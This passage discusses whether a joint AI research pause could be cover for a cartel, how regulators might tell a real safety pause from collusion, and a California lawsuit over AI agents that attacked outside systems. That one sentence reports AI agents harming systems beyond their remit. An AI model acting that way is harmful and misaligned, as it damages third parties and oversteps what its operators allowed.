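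AI developers could profit from a slowdown in a similar way. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter in late 2026. If the developers all agreed to spend less on research, each could cut its losses while its subscribers kept paying, without fearing that a rival would pull ahead. But on the assumptions used earlier, a three-month joint delay would cost a company growing as fast as Anthropic about $24 billion in a year, so a pause would be an expensive cover for a cartel. The suspicion of collusion is therefore more plausible for companies whose growth has stalled.

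Regulators could look at an agreement's terms to tell a safety pause from collusion. The safety purpose is more credible if a failed safety test triggers the pause, the pause ends once the developers have fixed the problem, and the agreement doesn't restrict prices or existing models. Felstead wants competition law to leave some room for a pause, but opposes a general exemption and would attach conditions to exclude ordinary collusion.

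Developers can also be sued for being too careless. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued the four companies and Meta over AI agents that had attacked outside systems. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction from a California court. If the court ordered all five companies to adopt the same safeguards, they would not need an agreement with one another to do so.
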